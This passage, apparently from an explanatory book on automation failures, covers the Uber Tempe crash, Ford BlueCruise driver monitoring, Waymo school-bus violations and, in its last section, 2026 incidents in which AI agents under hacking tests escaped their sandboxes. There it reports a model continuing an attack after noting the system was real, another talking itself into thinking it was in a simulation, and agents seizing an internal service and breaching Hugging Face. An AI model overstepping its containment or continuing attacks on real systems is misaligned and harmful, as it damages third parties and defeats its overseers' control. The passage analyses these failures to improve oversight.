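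The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and requires the FAA to check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before delegating its approval. The act also set a two-year deadline, after which the FAA could no longer certify airliners without a modern crew-alerting system. In December 2022, Congress lifted the deadline for the two 737 MAX models still awaiting approval, on condition that Boeing added other safety improvements to the whole fleet.

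An advisory group recommended in 2001 that the FAA revise its main rules on system safety assessments. The Joint Authorities Technical Review urged the FAA in 2019 to speed up this revision, and the FAA issued the revised rules in August 2024. In September 2025 the FAA again allowed Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates for some newly built 737 MAX aircraft, a task that FAA inspectors had taken over in 2019. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly, so the change did not return any authority over the design to Boeing.

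## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The ride-hailing company Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an experimental *automated driving system* (ADS), hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within set limits. Like Boeing, Uber relied on a person to make up for faults in its automation, in this case an operator who sat in the driver's seat ready to take over. But the ADS gave the operator no warning when it first detected an emergency.

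The system recorded what it detected and what it planned to do. Investigators used these data to reconstruct the crash second by second in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, it usually predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.

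| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
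| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, although two or three successive positions would have shown that she was moving sideways across the road. With no history, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept a classification long enough to build a new history, it also applied the goal assigned to that class, and so predicted that the supposed vehicle or bicycle would travel along the lane beside the car.

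The software could classify objects as pedestrians, but it did not assign a pedestrian outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still have predicted a crossing from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did. Yet part of the company knew about this hazard, since Uber's operators routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks and the company used motorised dummies to train them for it.

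### How much road the car needed

At 43 mph a car travels about 19.2 metres per second. The distance it needs to stop is its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration. Tempe police found that the Volvo could brake on that road at 0.92 *g*, or about 9 m/s², which gives

19.2² / (2 × 9) ≈ 20.5 metres.

Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², or 0.71 *g*, so its system needed more road.

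| At 43 mph | Distance |
|---|---|
| Travelled in 5.6 seconds | 107.5 m |
| Travelled in 1.2 seconds | 23.0 m |
| Travelled in 0.2 seconds | 3.8 m |
| Needed to stop at 0.92 *g* | 20.5 m |
| Needed to stop at Uber's limit of 0.71 *g* | 26.3 m |

When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car had about five times the distance it needed to stop. It could have started braking roughly 4.5 seconds later and still stopped in time. The NTSB gives a more cautious 3.5 seconds, apparently because it subtracted the whole braking time from the 5.6 seconds before impact, even though a car covers less distance each second as it brakes.

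When the software recognised the emergency, full braking would have stopped the car with about 2.5 metres to spare, but only if the brakes had responded almost instantly. Under Uber's limit on braking, the car could no longer stop in time.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if it required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. If braking within the limits could still prevent a collision after that, the car braked. If such braking could only make the collision less severe, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

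Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for something harmless. This was a real danger for an experimental system, and a sudden stop can cause a crash behind the car. As with the Patriot's alarms, even a low error rate can produce many false alarms if real emergencies are rare. But Uber's design dealt with false alarms by leaving real emergencies to the operator, without telling her that one had begun.

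Removing the one-second delay alone would have changed little. At the permitted rate, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, longer than the car had left. If the car had started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, with the same limits on braking force and how fast it could build up, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 34 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. After the crash, Uber let braking build up four times as fast. With that change and the same maximum force, the car would have hit her at about 22 mph, a speed that pedestrians survive far more often.

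The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving the car. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brake controller had no rule for conflicting commands. These were legitimate engineering problems, but Uber and Volvo solved them before testing resumed nine months after the crash.

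Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its emergency braking switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them by slowing enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the real car was travelling at or slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which the pedestrian function was supposed to work. Independent track tests by Thatcham Research in Britain, in which a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably, support the general result.

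### The operator and the company

The operator's phone began streaming a television show at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before she drove onto the public road. Footage from a camera inside the car showed that she spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards where she had put her phone. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

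Street lights lit the road, and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. This seems right, but a person supervising an automated car also has to decide whether it is about to brake by itself. An operator who had watched the car handle many obstacles might reasonably have waited, while the car travelled 19 metres every second.

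Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other followed the system's behaviour on a laptop and noted unusual events. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for these notes and removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two operators.

A second operator might have noticed Herzberg, but might also have discouraged the first from watching television. If each of two people looked away 34% of the time, independently of the other, both would be looking away about 12% of the time:

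0.34 × 0.34 ≈ 0.12.

Two colleagues in a car are not independent, since they can distract each other by talking or remind each other of the rules. The real figure could therefore be higher or lower.

Uber banned phone use and told operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. But supervisors rarely checked the recordings from the cameras inside the cars, and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule and dismissed nine. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe, and because supervisors rarely checked the recordings, nobody knows how many others used their phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. She had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

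The unit that ran the tests had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also acted as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission to test or to explain how it would keep operators attentive.

### Why people are poor monitors

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they cannot work out how to automate. The operator must then watch a machine that usually does the job better, and take over when it fails. The machine is likely to fail when the job is hardest, and the operator will have had little recent practice. Bainbridge argued that very reliable systems may need the most operator training,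 because their operators so rarely have to act.

She also drew on the work of Norman Mackworth, who studied *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for rare events, after British radar operators had missed signals during the Second World War. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he asked people to watch a pointer that moved one step every second. Twelve times each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps, and they had to report the jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three.

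*Automation complacency*, the insufficient monitoring of a system that has usually worked, fits the operator's behaviour better than a gradual loss of attention does. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. A drive through a city is also less monotonous than Mackworth's clock, and a gradual loss of attention cannot explain why she started a television show before the drive. Automation complacency is related to the automation bias that some people saw in the Patriot crews.

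Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested complacency in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants tracked a moving target and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while a program monitored gauges for faults. There were 16 faults every ten minutes, and participants had to catch the ones the program missed. For some participants, the program always caught the same number, either 14 or 9. For others, it alternated between the two every ten minutes. Participants with the constant program noticed about a third of its misses, while those with the changing program noticed about four-fifths.

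In a second experiment, the participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught almost every miss. This suggests that people can monitor automation well if they have nothing else to do, at least in half-hour sessions with frequent failures. It makes Uber's decision to have the operator take notes as well look worse, and also the operator's own conduct, because she added the show as a further distraction. But the faults in the experiment came every minute or so, whereas an operator on a quiet road might wait hours for a dangerous one. The NTSB cites this experiment and concludes from the wider research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

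### Ford BlueCruise and the watching camera

When Uber resumed testing, it again put two people in each car. It also added a camera system that alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Many ordinary cars now have similar cameras, but two fatal crashes in 2024 showed what such systems can miss.

Both crashes involved 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on certain motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. Unlike an ADS, BlueCruise is a partial automation system, so the driver must watch the road constantly. In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February, a Ford hit a stationary car at about 75 mph and killed its driver. In Philadelphia on 3 March, another Ford hit a stationary car at 72 mph and pushed it into a second one, killing the drivers of those two cars. Neither the Ford drivers nor their cars braked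 or steered away.

Ford's camera tracked the driver's eyes and head, and gave an alert if the driver looked away from the road for five seconds. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the timer. A driver could therefore avoid alerts while looking at the road less than 4% of the time.

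The San Antonio driver received two alerts in the half-minute before the crash, the second with eight seconds left. In the last five seconds he looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Another passage in the report puts his total time looking at the road at 0.4 seconds. The system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

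In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver facing forward throughout the last five seconds. A still image showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another person look at a phone in the same position in a similar car, the system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. The system also could not detect impairment, and the Philadelphia driver had been drinking.

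Euro NCAP, a European car safety programme, has stricter criteria for its top ratings. A system must detect a driver who looks away for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and a glance at the road resets this count only if it lasts two seconds. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a system that met these criteria might have warned him. The NTSB recommended that American regulators require warnings for repeated short glances away from the road and that monitoring systems distinguish between looking at the road and looking at a phone held in front of it.

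Ford had accepted a compromise similar to Uber's. Above 65 mph, its cruise control did not slow down for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving, because at long range they could misidentify a sign or bridge as a stopped car. Ford said it would not have expected the separate emergency braking system to react in these conditions either. The driver therefore had to compensate for a known limitation of the automation, while BlueCruise made it easier to stop paying attention.

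Two crashes are too few to show how often driver monitoring fails, and nobody counts the crashes it prevents. The NTSB considers Ford's camera an improvement over systems that only check for a hand on the wheel. It also cites a study of two other manufacturers' cars by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. In that study, partial automation did not lower crash rates compared with collision-avoidance systems alone.

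### Who was to blame in Tempe

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of Herzberg's death. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross in front of the car away from a crosswalk, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement. A brick path on the central reservation seemed to lead to the place where she crossed, although there were signs prohibiting pedestrians from crossing there. The city later removed the path.

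Prosecutors considered the question of legal liability, which the NTSB does not assign. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the county attorney who reviewed the case, announced that she found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

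The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of outcome a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, even if that person had little control over it, which protects the system and the company behind it.

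Much of the Tempe case fits Elish's description. Uber decided how the software handled pedestrians, switched off the Volvo's braking, removed the second operator and seldom checked the videos. The operator had to compensate for all of these decisions, none of which she had made. The decisions affected 40 cars in Tempe, so another inattentive operator could easily have had the same accident.

But the operator had more control than Elish's account suggests. According to the NTSB, she streamed a show throughout the drive, although company rules and Arizona law prohibited watching one, and she could probably have prevented the death by looking up. Her lawyers argued that she was only listening to the show and had been looking at messages on her work phone. If the NTSB is right, the case for holding her responsible is strong. People who accept a job protecting others from a dangerous machine have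 a duty to try to do it, and the threat of punishment may help them keep trying when nothing seems to be happening.

The operator's responsibility does not reduce Uber's. An attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg, and the Volvo's own brakes might have too. Uber also had more time to consider the danger. It had already caught 18 of its 254 operators using phones, so it could foresee that some would stop paying attention. The legal outcome is weak because only the operator faced a criminal penalty. Polk's brief public explanation did not settle whether Uber had behaved reasonably or whether Arizona's criminal law was poorly suited to decisions spread across a company.

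The Philadelphia case supports Elish's argument less, because the Ford driver had been drinking and was travelling 27 mph over the speed limit. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the court had not yet set a trial date. Even if she is convicted, other drivers will still have a camera that counts looking at a phone as looking at the road, unless Ford changes it.

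## Waymo vehicles and school buses, 2025 and 2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, so no operator can brake when the automated driving system (ADS) makes a mistake. In the autumn of 2025, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. American drivers generally must stop for such a bus and wait while its red lights flash or its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side, is extended.

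None of these passes led to a collision, so there was a hazard but no accident. Waymo updated its software in November 2025, but the violations continued. Two federal agencies are investigating, and neither has reached a final finding.

### An old feature and a new prediction method

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The automated driving system already had features to keep a car from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version that changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the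 way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

Waymo does not describe the incorrect predictions. The system may have predicted that the bus would soon pull away, which would make a car waiting in front of it look like an obstacle.

The older feature had not caused this behaviour before, and the new prediction method may well have been better in most situations. But a car should keep out of a school bus's way and also remain stopped while the bus loads children. The update brought these two requirements into conflict, and the software sometimes prioritised keeping out of the way. Waymo's fix gives priority to remaining stopped.

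Engineers who tested the two parts separately would probably have missed the problem, and ordinary test driving might have missed it too. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) puts the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. In those seven weeks its cars covered about 14 million miles, which gives

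14,000,000 / 12 ≈ 1.2 million miles per citation.

Waymo vehicles must have illegally passed more school buses than the number of citations, since a citation requires a camera or a witness. Even so, a test fleet could drive a very long way without encountering the problem.

Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, the month before the release. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the failures were new, the earlier miles belonged to different software and did not predict how the new version would behave around school buses. Those miles, like Ariane 4's flights, are still good evidence about whatever had not changed.

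### Twelve citations and nineteen videos

Waymo's first known event was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. The company found it through its own monitoring. On the same day, in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus and halted. It then drove across the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. A media report of the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. Given how far the fleet drove, the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

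Waymo cars had also illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The school district's bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district found the violations after the Atlanta case, when it looked through footage from the cameras on its buses' stop arms. It had recorded 19 by 14 November. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

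Waymo's engineers had meanwhile noticed that such events were becoming more frequent, and identified the cause in October. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release. It reached the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December a second committee reviewed the problem, along with figures on how often human drivers pass school buses, and decided on a recall. Waymo filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owned all of them and had already updated them, so none had to be brought in. The filing put the company's explanation on the public record and gave NHTSA a stated remedy to check.

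Waymo's explanation does not account for all the violations on the videos. Even if all 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault came from Austin, at least seven of the district's 19 violations remain unexplained. The district also dates the first violation to the first week of classes, in August, before most of the fleet received the new software in mid-September, although a few cars may have had it earlier.

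Waymo's account describes cars that stopped or were stopping for a bus and then drove on. Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car neither stops nor visibly slows. Hafezizadeh, speaking for the Austin district in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, also said that some cars had not stopped. Those cars may have failed to recognise the bus or its signals, which would be a different fault. The November release made other changes to how the cars behave around school buses, so Waymo's engineers had evidently found more than one thing to improve.

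### The request to suspend service

On 5 November Waymo told the Austin district that software updates were in place. The district then recorded five more violations and, on 20 November, asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. By then the violations had averaged 1.5 a week, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025).

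Four days later, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it had stopped service at those times or planned to, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo refused to suspend service. Wayne Sneed, the district's police chief, told WSMV that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" (*Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025).

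The five November violations are weaker evidence against the fix than they first seemed. All had happened by 14 November, three days before the last cars received the new software, so the cars involved may still have been running the old version. If so, Waymo's mistake was telling the district that the updates were in place when it had only begun to install them. Installing an update in stages is good practice, because a bad release then reaches only a few cars at first.

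A violation on 1 December is harder to explain this way, because every affected car had been running the new software for two weeks by then. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the district told Reuters that the violation showed the changes had not solved the problem.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later event in Austin that had a different cause. The report is preliminary and may change.

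At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, before any other vehicle did. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice but does not steer it. A fourth car passed the bus. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the stop arms, followed by the car behind it.

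In the autumn, the software had moved a waiting car because it calculated that the car was blocking somebody. In January, the car waited while its system queried a human assistant, who wrongly answered that the school bus had no active signals. The November fix could not have prevented this even if it worked perfectly, because it kept the car stopped only when the system registered active signals. An STPA, the hazard analysis based on Leveson's accident model, would list the software fault and the assistant's error as separate causes of the same unsafe action.

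The NTSB has not said why the assistant answered "No". Relevant facts would include what the camera images showed, how long the assistant looked at them, and whether the four cars driving past made the bus seem inactive. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the agency's findings, because the NTSB has not determined any cause.

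Unlike Uber's operator in Tempe, a remote assistant sees a scene only when a car sends a request, so long uneventful periods of watching are less of a problem. But the assistant has to understand an unfamiliar street quickly, from a distance, and may be answering many requests. In a filing with the CPUC, California's utilities commission, Waymo said its cars wait for an answer when they ask for confirmation at a dark traffic light. During a power cut in December 2025, requests rose far above their usual number and answers took longer. The NTSB does not mention such a backlog in its account of 12 January.

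A single "No" was apparently enough to send the car past the bus. A wrong "No" can send a car into a group of children, which is far worse than the delay caused by a wrong "Yes". Waymo could require a second person to confirm a "No", or let the car move only if its own sensors also detected no flashing lights. Either rule would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic behind a parked bus, but that is a much less serious problem. Five weeks before the event, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had asked for the criteria by which the software or an assistant decides that a car may pass a stopped school bus. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about remote assistants across the industry.

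### How to tell whether a fix worked

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy is adequate. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA wrote that it knew of "a large number of reported incidents" and most had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the opening document, reports that NHTSA marked the total as confidential. The query was still open on 19 November.

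The word "most" is less damning than it sounds, because the two periods differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete. Roughly 36 school weeks passed between then and the opening of the query. If violations had continued at exactly the old weekly rate, the share after the fix would have been

36 / (9 + 36) = 80%.

A share of 55% would therefore mean that the weekly rate had fallen by about two-thirds, if the fleet and the reporting had stayed the same. Without the total or the dates, nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can calculate this properly. But any violations by updated cars show that the fix did not remove every cause.

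Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is compatible with NHTSA's account, because the later incidents may all have happened during the winter. Waymo's claim also concerns how its cars behave now, while NHTSA is asking whether the November 2025 remedy was adequate, and later updates could have solved a problem that the recall did not.

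Koopman counts two failed fixes and asks how anyone can be confident the next time a company announces that a problem is solved. Engineers can replay recorded encounters through the new software and check that the car stays stopped. This is a good test of whether they have removed a known cause. Waymo's recall report mentions only "successful validation" before the release and does not describe it. Replaying the autumn recordings would not have revealed the wrong answer in January, because a person made that mistake.

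The other test is to count violations on the road, which takes longer than people tend to expect. If violations occur at random at an average of *r* per week, the chance of seeing none in *t* weeks is e^(−*rt*), which falls to 5% when *rt* is about 3. So it takes about 3/*r* weeks without a violation to be reasonably sure that the true rate is below *r*.

| Rate to rule out, in violations per week | Quiet school weeks needed |
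|---|---|
| 1.5 (Austin, autumn 2025) | 2 |
| 0.15 | 20 |
| 0.015 | 200 |

About 20 weeks of school passed between the end of March and Waymo's statement in November 2026. If Austin's cameras and Waymo's service there stayed the same, a clean record over that time is good evidence that the rate has fallen to a tenth of what it was, or lower, but it cannot show that the problem is gone. The record includes only the events that a camera or a person caught. Koopman points out that Atlanta's reports came from people who happened to see the events. No crash occurred, so the rules that require companies to report crashes would not have revealed them. Each new software release also weakens the evidence a little, because a later update could introduce a similar conflict.

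### Human drivers and standing down

According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Both could be true, since Waymo was describing the updated cars and Koopman was describing the whole record.

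To check either claim, one would need to know how often Waymo's cars meet a stopped bus. School Transportation News reports that Austin's schools see a little over 7,000 illegal passes by all drivers. If that is a yearly total and a school year has 36 weeks, it comes to about 194 a week. Waymo's share in the autumn of 2025 was then

1.5 / 194 ≈ 0.8%.

Waymo's cars did worse than human drivers if they made up less than 0.8% of the vehicles that met Austin's stopped buses. This seems likely for a company with about 3,000 cars spread over several cities, so Koopman is probably right that they did worse. His figure of ten times worse would require a share of about 0.08%. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and the answer would supply the missing number.

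Human drivers set a low standard. On 12 January, five of them passed the same bus as the Waymo car, four of them while the Waymo car was stopped. If Waymo had suspended its service, some of its passengers would have travelled with drivers like these. Waymo could also point out that its cars hit nobody and that their pedestrian-detecting sensors were working throughout. That is reassuring, but 20 passes without a collision are too few to prove much. Even if each pass carried a 10% chance of a collision, there would be about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of having none in 20 passes.

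Koopman asks when a company should stand down a fleet that it knows is breaking a traffic law. The district had asked Waymo for a pause of about eight hours a day, in one city, until it could show that the cars obeyed the law. The event of 12 January happened during those hours. A comparison with the average driver does not settle Koopman's question, because the district had not asked whether driverless taxis are a good idea. Waymo also had less drastic options. Koopman suggests that it could have put safety drivers in the cars, or used the apps that track school buses to keep the cars away from them.

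The case for a pause was strongest in late November 2025, when the district had 19 recordings and Waymo's update had no track record on the road. The case weakened as weeks without reported incidents added up, and by the autumn of 2026 it was probably weak, if Waymo's claim about citations is correct.

Koopman proposes that states give driverless fleets penalty points, as they do human drivers, and make a fleet stop operating or avoid certain situations after repeated violations. A limit designed for one person would ground any large fleet almost immediately. A fleet that drives two million miles a week covers as much distance as about 8,700 people who each drive 12,000 miles a year. The limit would have to be set per mile or, better, per encounter with a school bus. But a regulator would set it in advance, whereas in Austin the company that owned the cars decided whether they were safe enough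 to keep running.

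## AI agents that reached real systems during tests, 2026

In July 2026 the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies had meant to run the tests on isolated networks. Anthropic did not know that its test network was not isolated. OpenAI's staff had seen signs since late May that their isolation was failing, but they let the tests continue.

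### Why developers test agents on simulated networks

An *AI agent* is a program that uses a language model to work towards a goal in many steps. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. In the tests described here, nobody planned these steps in advance or approved them one by one.

An AI agent that can find weaknesses in a computer network could help the network's owners repair them, but it could also help criminals exploit them. Before releasing a model, developers therefore measure how well it can hack and use the result to decide which safeguards it needs. One common test is a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the agent has to break into another machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag.

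To measure a model's full ability, developers switch off some of the released product's protections, such as filters that block hacking. The test's safety therefore depends heavily on the *sandbox*, the closed environment in which the agent works. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that such tests are safe only if the containment is adequate.

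### A simulation with an open connection

Anthropic ran some of its capture-the-flag tests in environments built by a contractor, Irregular. It told the models that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection until late July. It does not explain what each had expected the other to do. As with the thruster file for Mars Climate Orbiter, each side could easily have assumed that the other had checked.

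The false instruction made the missing isolation more dangerous. Anthropic had left the models' safety training in place, so a model might still have refused to attack a system it recognised as real. But the instruction gave it a reason to dismiss evidence that the system was real. This was a common-cause failure, because a single wrong assumption weakened two protections that looked independent: the isolation and the model's own refusal.

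The July disclosure covers six test runs with three models. In four of the runs, the model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack.

Another model, Mythos 5, published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had written early on that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. The third model, an unreleased research version, broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. It was the newest of the three, so newer models may behave better, but three uncontrolled cases are too few to show this, as Anthropic warns.

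### Why the break-ins went unnoticed

Anthropic started looking for such incidents only after OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own agents had escaped. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began reviewing 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found the three incidents on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If someone at Anthropic had read 1,000 of these records at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the six would have been only

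1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4%.

The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not detected anything. Anthropic gives no reason, but says that the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. An organisation that protects a system poorly may not watch it closely either. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, did itself detect the much larger intrusion by OpenAI's agents, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

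The first review missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August, and they included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million records, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, although Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to read the 9.2 million records that the first stage had flagged. If Claude tends to overlook certain signs that a system is real, it might also miss them when reviewing records.

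### What OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in

OpenAI was testing several models with ExploitGym, a hacking test, including an unreleased research model that later did most of the damage. The agents were supposed to work separately and without access to the open internet. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
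| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | An alert about network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared internal service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | No new signs reported | Restarted the cybersecurity tests |
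| 19 and 20 July | A new alert, then evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | Stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

The agents had regained internet access by 8 July, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected.

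The technical report concludes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they should have done so.

### The decision of 27 June

OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons, so any explanation is a guess. ExploitGym asks agents to attack computers, so a successful run can produce activity that would be alarming anywhere else. Staff who see many such alerts may come to treat them as normal, as the operators at Moerdijk did with alarms during a restart. Nobody had yet seen a group of agents break into another company, and judging the staff as if they had would be hindsight bias.

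Even so, the agents were using an internal service to move around OpenAI's network, which was not part of their task. A pause would also have been cheap. If *p* is the chance that an alert is the start of a break-in, stopping is worthwhile when

*p* > cost of a pause / cost of a break-in.

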